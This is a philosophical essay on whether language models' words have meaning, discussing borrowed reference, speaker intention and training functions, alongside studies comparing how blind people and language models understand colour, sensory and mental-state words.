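Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a further difficulty using the word "and". The word seems an ideal case for Piantadosi and Hill, since its meaning may be nothing more than its role in inference. We can infer "A and B" from the two sentences A and B, and we can infer each of them from "A and B". But an electrical switch that is on only when both its inputs are on follows the same pattern, and nobody thinks the switch means "and". The pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the things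 it joins are already claims that can be true or false.

A defender could reply that a pattern of two inputs and an output will turn up in many places, whereas the pattern of a whole language is much more distinctive, just as a full street map fits fewer towns than a sketch of one crossroads. But a map that fitted a town by coincidence wouldn't be a map *of* that town. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, whose theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, included links to the senses and to behaviour in a concept's role. If those links are essential, this reply to the demand for grounding itself requires grounding.

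### Reference borrowed from other speakers

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many words are tied to the world much as maps are. A map is usually of a particular town because somebody surveyed that town, and copies of the map show the same town. Similarly, we can use a name for somebody we know nothing about because we got it from other people, who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to the person who was given the name.

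Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, which means she must be referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano too. Its training text, which Bender and Koller call mere form, consists of words that people have used to talk about things, and a system that belongs to the same community of speakers can use those words to refer to the same things.

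Kripke added that a speaker has to intend to use a name for the same person as whoever she learned it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. This condition could be a problem for models, because it is unclear whether they can intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen think the necessary intention is very slight, perhaps only to speak as the community does, and see no clear argument that models can't have it. Millière and Buckner describe other ways round the problem. One is that a model doesn't need the intention because its design already ensures that it carries on using words as people have. Another is that even mechanical repetition can pass on a reference, as it may when a small child repeats a name.

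A related proposal compares a model to a photocopier, which produces meaningful copies without intending anything. But models also seem to make up names, such as names for parts of a picture they have made out of typed characters, and they can't have copied what those names refer to. Supporters of the comparison have answered that we may be justified in attributing intentions to a model if that is the best way to explain what it does.

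Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to meaning at all. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them. This is a problem for anyone who says that a model selects its sentences for their meaning, but not for Mandelkern and Linzen, who hold that what a word refers to depends on its history. They could say that the two models would use the same words to refer to different things, just as the same name can refer to different people.

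However, borrowed reference doesn't amount to understanding. Lucy can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. In the same way, a model's word "believe" might refer to belief because ours does, even if the model had no idea that a belief can be wrong. So if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have answered the objection that a model's words are about nothing, but they haven't shown that the model satisfies the word requirement.

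### Whether somebody has to mean it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models don't have any. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model has had contact with the world.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everybody else can see it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that her statement is false, so what "bat" means here must depend on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that seem to have only one meaning. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes can determine which one she is using. These attitudes needn't be conscious, and a child can have them without the concept of meaning. The child only needs a concept that corresponds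 to the word and explains why she says it.

This argument supports the premise that nobody can mean anything by "believe" without having beliefs. That premise would link the requirements, because a model that satisfied the word requirement would then have at least some beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's sentences to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of English words. We can still learn from the chatbot because we choose the interpretation that is most useful to us. For example, if we have asked which mammals can fly, we take "bat" to mean the animal.

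Their reasons for thinking that models lack these attitudes are less convincing. The first is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the initial vector, before the model takes account of the surrounding words. The second is that developers can train the same kind of network on brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in its numbers identifies them as language, but the signals in a human nerve don't carry labels either. The third is that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, but this leaves open what the models learned in order to do so.

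Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe an unconscious intention as a connection from an internal representation to what somebody says. Researchers can look for such connections in a model, as they did when they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". If they found separate patterns for the two kinds of bat, and switching them changed how the model continued its sentence, it would be hard to insist that nothing in the model determined which kind it was writing about. A sceptic could still ask what makes either pattern about bats.

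### What training selects for

Many philosophers answer questions like that by appealing to *function*, meaning what a state is supposed to do. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs when a fly is nearby, but sometimes when a bee is. It is natural to say that the state is about flies, since frogs have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies. When a bee sets it off, it misrepresents the bee. If the state were instead about whatever caused it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong.

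Training also selects some internal states over others, so it might give a model's states functions. But if a model has learned only to predict text, those functions seem to concern words rather than the world. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin for this objection. It applies more to a bare language model than to a chatbot with a specific task. For example, a chatbot might have to work out from a patient's messages whether she should see a doctor about a rash. If it is wrong about the rash, it has failed, however natural its sentences are. So the states that help it succeed have the function of tracking the condition of the patient's skin as well as her words.

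Such a chatbot could share our concept of a rash even though it has never seen or felt one. People often have concepts of things they don't properly understand. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints. We still say he has a false belief about arthritis, because he uses the word as part of a community and would accept his doctor's correction. A chatbot that changed its use of "rash" when doctors or patients corrected it might have the concept for similar reasons.

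This contrast between chatbots and language models was clearer when a language model only continued text. Most chatbots are now language models with further training, so the answer depends on what that training does. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can supply the missing function. When people prefer accurate answers and developers adjust the model to match, the adjustment favours internal states that help the model to be right about the world. If this is correct, whether a model represents things outside language depends on whether its training rewarded, among other things, being right about the world, and a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

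The theory explains how a model's states can be about more than the statistics of its text. But raters' preferences are an imperfect guide to accuracy, so it may be unclear whether a state has the function of being accurate or of pleasing the raters. The case for accuracy is stronger when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests. But learning to be right about programs doesn't teach a model to be right about rashes or beliefs.

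### What would ground "believe"

We can't point at a belief as we can at a coconut. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that we can teach somebody the word "glee" by pointing to a person who looks and acts gleeful and has reason to, and then to a person who doesn't. Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted whether words for private experiences could be grounded this way, because nothing would show a learner that she had made a mistake. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues answer that we are good enough at inferring other people's experiences from their behaviour to agree on what such words mean.

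But people who believe that a shop is open don't look any particular way. Ana looks like anybody else until she walks there with her shopping bag and finds it shut. A teacher can instead point to how her actions, words and surprise fit together. As with the hungry man in Sellars's story, this makes sense only to a learner who also has some idea of what Ana wants. The Nicaraguan adults with few signs for mental states suggest that seeing such behaviour isn't always enough.

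A model that learns only from text never sees Ana walk to the shop, but it does read a great deal of what people say, and saying things is one of the main ways people show what they believe. In this respect it has better access to belief than to coconuts, since text contains people's actual words but only descriptions of coconuts. It has more evidence if it can also check what people say. For example, when a user writes that a program works and the model runs it and finds that it doesn't, the model has both the claim and the fact that makes it false.

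The word "believe" could also be tied to the model's own inner states. If some models have beliefs, each of them contains examples of what the word refers to, which no model does for "coconut", and it wouldn't need a camera to find them. The word would still have to be connected to those states in the right way, and experiments on self-reports have so far found such connections to be patchy. Ordinary training isn't well suited to creating them. If a model answers "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday", a rater can check the day but can't tell from the answer whether "I believe" matches anything inside the model. Even a perfect connection would tie the word only to the model's own beliefs, so to apply it to Ana, the model would still have to go by what she says and does.

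If words can borrow their reference, other people's usage is enough for the model's word "believe" to refer to belief, whether or not the model has any beliefs. "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday" would then be a claim about the model, and it would be false if the model had no such belief. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the sentence would be neither true nor false, because it would make no claim. Borrowed reference leaves open how much the model understands about believing, just as it leaves open how much somebody blind from birth understands about the colour red.

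## Experiments on word meaning learned without perception

The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind could not come to understand colour by having it explained. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes his example of a blind person who learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks yellow is how marigolds feel to the touch. This person would be in much the same position as Lucy, who could refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

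Researchers can test Locke's claim on people who learned colour words entirely from other speakers. They can also study language models that learned only from text and so lack every sense, not just sight. Both kinds of study can show how much of what sighted people know about a word can be learned from other words.

### A blind child's "look"

Blind children begin to say "look" and "see" at around two and a half, about as early as sighted children, and use them about as often. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of what these words mean to a blind girl called Kelli. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box* reports that when an adult in their research told blind children to "look up", the children reached up and explored the space above them with their hands. Sighted children turned their heads upwards, even when blindfolded.

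*A blind child's meaning for look* describes a replication with a totally blind three-year-old boy. During informal play, the researchers told him at different times to look at, touch, listen to or taste things. He explored an object with his hands when told to look at it but responded differently when told to touch it, which suggests that "look" was not just another word for "touch" for him.

By the age of four, Kelli also knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Locke's blind person wouldn't know this, because someone who thinks yellow is a texture would expect to check it by touch. Young blind children also understand that a person can look without seeing. So Kelli used "look" in a way that suited her own senses, and she knew something about what other people do with their eyes.

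Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, looked for finer distinctions in adults by comparing how 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people understood verbs for seeing, touching, giving off light and making sounds. Both groups distinguished staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief, and a flash from a glow, which is dimmer and steadier. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reports that the two groups judged the similarity of such words almost identically, and that deaf adults know a great deal about words for sounds.

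Judging that two words are similar is limited evidence of understanding them. Someone might think "stare" and "gaze" are similar because she has heard them in similar sentences, yet have little idea why anybody would stare.

### Why a banana is yellow

Blind people also largely agree with sighted people about which colours are alike. In a 1978 study by Gloria Marmor, described in The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, people who had been blind from early in life said they had learned this from chance remarks about things like rubies and sunsets, and from conversations about how to dress to please sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that blind people also tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

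Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, went beyond similarity and asked for predictions and explanations. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, summarises three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 things. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But the groups agreed about whether two things of the same kind would be the same colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books.

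Blind participants could have picked up these facts about strawberries and stop signs in conversation, so for the second experiment the researchers invented an island with its own objects, such as green gems that the islanders use for power. Participants guessed whether the next object of the same kind would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, although they had never heard of these objects before the experiment.

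The third experiment asked why things have the colours they do. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes them easier to see. Blind people could give sensible explanations even when they had the colour wrong. In an example from Indiana Public Media, somebody said that polar bears are black because this helps them absorb heat and stay warm. The speaker was wrong about the bears' colour but knew that black absorbs heat and that an animal's colour can be useful to it.

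Another experiment bears on Sellars's point that daylight is the right light for judging colours. Researchers described unfamiliar objects that were one colour by day and another at night, and asked 20 blind and 15 sighted people which colour to call them. Both groups normally chose the daytime colour, but they chose the nighttime colour if people used the object at night. A blind person can't tell a tie's colour by looking, which Sellars thought was part of having the concept *green*. But she can have much of the battery of concepts that goes with it, including some understanding of which conditions matter for judging colour.

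### Hippos with fur

Blind people might learn what things look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". If so, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim, Elli and Bedny tested this by asking 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The table shows how closely individuals' piles matched those of the sighted group, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last column is higher when sighted people described their piles in fewer words and agreed on which words to use.

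| Sorted by | Sighted individuals | Blind individuals | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants differed most about colour, even though it was by far the easiest to describe. They agreed most about shape, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants' mistakes support this. Half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55 per cent said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Knowing an animal's kind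 doesn't help much with colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Locke's view suggests another explanation, which Kim and colleagues can't rule out. Blind people know shapes by touch, so descriptions of shape may tell them more than descriptions of colour. There is also some evidence that the colour facts they learn remain somewhat isolated. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. This is a little like what happened to Mrs T's memory of McKinley's assassination. But blind people have no practical reason to sort fruit by colour, and the island experiment shows that they can reason about colour when a question requires it.

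### Colour words in language models

Language models learn colour words from enormous amounts of text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how the models of the time arranged colours with how people perceive them. The models' arrangement partly matched the human one, in which red is closer to orange than to green. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match was unlikely, because people's use of colour words depends on much besides perception.

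A learner who knew only how colour words are arranged relative to one another couldn't tell which colour was red. If we moved every name on a colour wheel three places round, each name would still have the same neighbours. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick investigated how many examples a model needs to match such words to what they refer to. They tested compass directions on grids of numbers, and colours using numerical codes for the shades. The results suggest that a few examples can be enough if a model already has roughly the right arrangement. But the codes are symbols too, so the colour experiment doesn't connect the words with anything the model perceives.

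In his contribution to a *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea asks whether learning how colours resemble one another might give a model something like a sensory representation of them, in which it could run simulations. He leaves the question open. He also thinks "concept" is a theoretical term that we can define more or less strictly. If having a concept only requires being able to combine it freely with others, many more systems have concepts than if it also requires links to perception and feeling.

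Models can also locate a new concept among ones they already have. In 2025 Ningyu Xu and colleagues gave models a reverse-dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. They found that models could derive concepts from descriptions in relation to other concepts, and that the resulting representations predicted people's judgements of similarity. The task resembles that of Harnad's learner, who works out "Schadenfreude" from words she already knows, so the results don't show whether the models understood the words in the descriptions.

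### The same question for blind people and a model

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects are likely to have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the 60 objects, such as a fairy tale book or fruit sweets, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers.

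Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects whose colour serves a purpose. The researchers compared each participant's answers with the average answers of 40 of the sighted people. The average correlation was 0.72 for the other sighted people and 0.59 for the blind participants. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with both groups' answers.

One blind participant explained their answer by saying that fairy tale books are usually for children, and that colours grab a child's attention. A sighted participant mentioned the fairy tale books at home. GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by writing "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had presumably learned to write this from people who had seen manuals.

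The blind participants and GPT-4 seem to have different strengths. GPT-4 can give the colours of axolotls (pink) and aardvarks (brown), while half of the blind people in the earlier study didn't say that bananas are yellow. A model can memorise arbitrary facts because it learns from so much text (a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text). A blind person hears far less and has to work more out. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 also reasons from what colours are for or relies mainly on memory. Imaginary objects like those on the island would test this better than fairy tale books.

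It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned only from text. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as text-only, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) classifies GPT-4 as a model that also learned from images.

### Rating flowers by smell

Xu and colleagues compared people and models on a much wider range of words, using existing ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measure qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measure how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much they experience it by acting with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso. The word "flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for the torso.

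Four older models rated the same words. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Learned from | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
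| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All the models did best on the general scales. Actions may be especially hard because people rarely describe them in detail, or because knowledge of them depends more on having a body.

By this measure, learning from images did little for Gemini, but a finer comparison suggests that it does bring models' ratings closer to people's. Xu and colleagues calculated how much closer GPT-4's ratings were to people's than GPT-3.5's on each scale, and how much closer Gemini's were than PaLM's. The improvement tended to be greater on scales more closely related to sight, including those for touch and for how easy something is to imagine. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26 per cent for the Google models. Xu and colleagues call this a pilot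 analysis, since companies reveal little about how they train models, and GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

These ratings measure how well a model estimates people's ratings of a word, which is narrower than understanding the word. A low score means that the model is bad at guessing what people experience. Someone with no sense of smell might also be bad at guessing how much other people associate flowers with smell, but we wouldn't conclude that she lacked the concept of a flower. A high score wouldn't show that a model had anything like the experience, either. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) discusses training models on people's ratings as a cheaper alternative to training them on pictures and sounds. If that worked, a model would predict people's ratings of flowers more accurately without ever having smelled one.

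### What blind people have besides language

Colour is a good test of what people can learn from language because nothing we hear or touch resembles it. But blind people understand what others tell them about colour partly through their other senses. The person who thought polar bears were black had presumably felt the sun's warmth. Kelli couldn't see that her dog was golden, but she could stroke it while somebody told her its colour. She could also ask questions, and adults could correct her about what she was holding.

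A text-only model has no senses, and no human group matches it, because nobody has ever learned a language without any. The studies of blind people therefore show that someone can learn a great deal about colour without seeing it, but not that she could have done so without perceiving anything. The samples were also small, and researchers in at least two of the studies recruited blind participants at a National Federation of the Blind convention, so those participants may not be typical.

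### "Know" and "believe"

*Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* reports the experiment that bears most directly on "know". 18 people born blind and 18 sighted people heard about an observer looking at or listening to another person, then judged how likely the observer was to know things such as the person's age or eye colour. Both groups thought that an observer who was close by or had longer to look or listen was more likely to know, and that hair colour was easier to make out than eye colour. The blind participants' answers about seeing varied more.

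People who have never seen anything can grasp how seeing leads to knowing, including some of its limits. For the word requirement, this means that even if understanding "know" or "believe" takes the concept of seeing, a speaker need not have seen anything. Lack of sight alone also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 failed to predict that Sam would recognise popcorn through a transparent bag, although blind people have other senses to help them learn what looking can reveal.

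"Know" and "believe" also seem to be words that can be learned well from language. Blind people did best when there was a reason for an object's colour and worst when they simply had to know the colour. Much of understanding belief is understanding its reasons and consequences, such as why Ana thinks the shop is open and what she will do about it.

But abstract words may depend on experience more than we might expect. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. Earlier research had found that people's lists for abstract nouns include many sensory, social and emotional features. There was a large and consistent gap between the models' lists and people's. Such lists show what comes to mind first, and a model could associate different things with "belief" than we do and still understand that beliefs can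 be false. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models learn abstract words just as people do.

Better experiments on blind people also couldn't show whether someone without beliefs could learn the word "believe". Blind people learn "yellow" without having seen yellow, but everyone who learns "believe" already has beliefs, unless Davidson is right. We therefore have no human example of someone who learned the word without having beliefs. The study of Nicaraguan signers suggests that having beliefs isn't enough to understand the word.

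If a language model has no beliefs, its relation to the word "believe" may be like a blind person's to "yellow". It could describe what causes beliefs, what they lead to and how they go wrong, but have no beliefs of its own to apply the word to. If it does have beliefs, it may be more like Kelli, who learned "look" from people who use their eyes and applied it to what she did with her hands.
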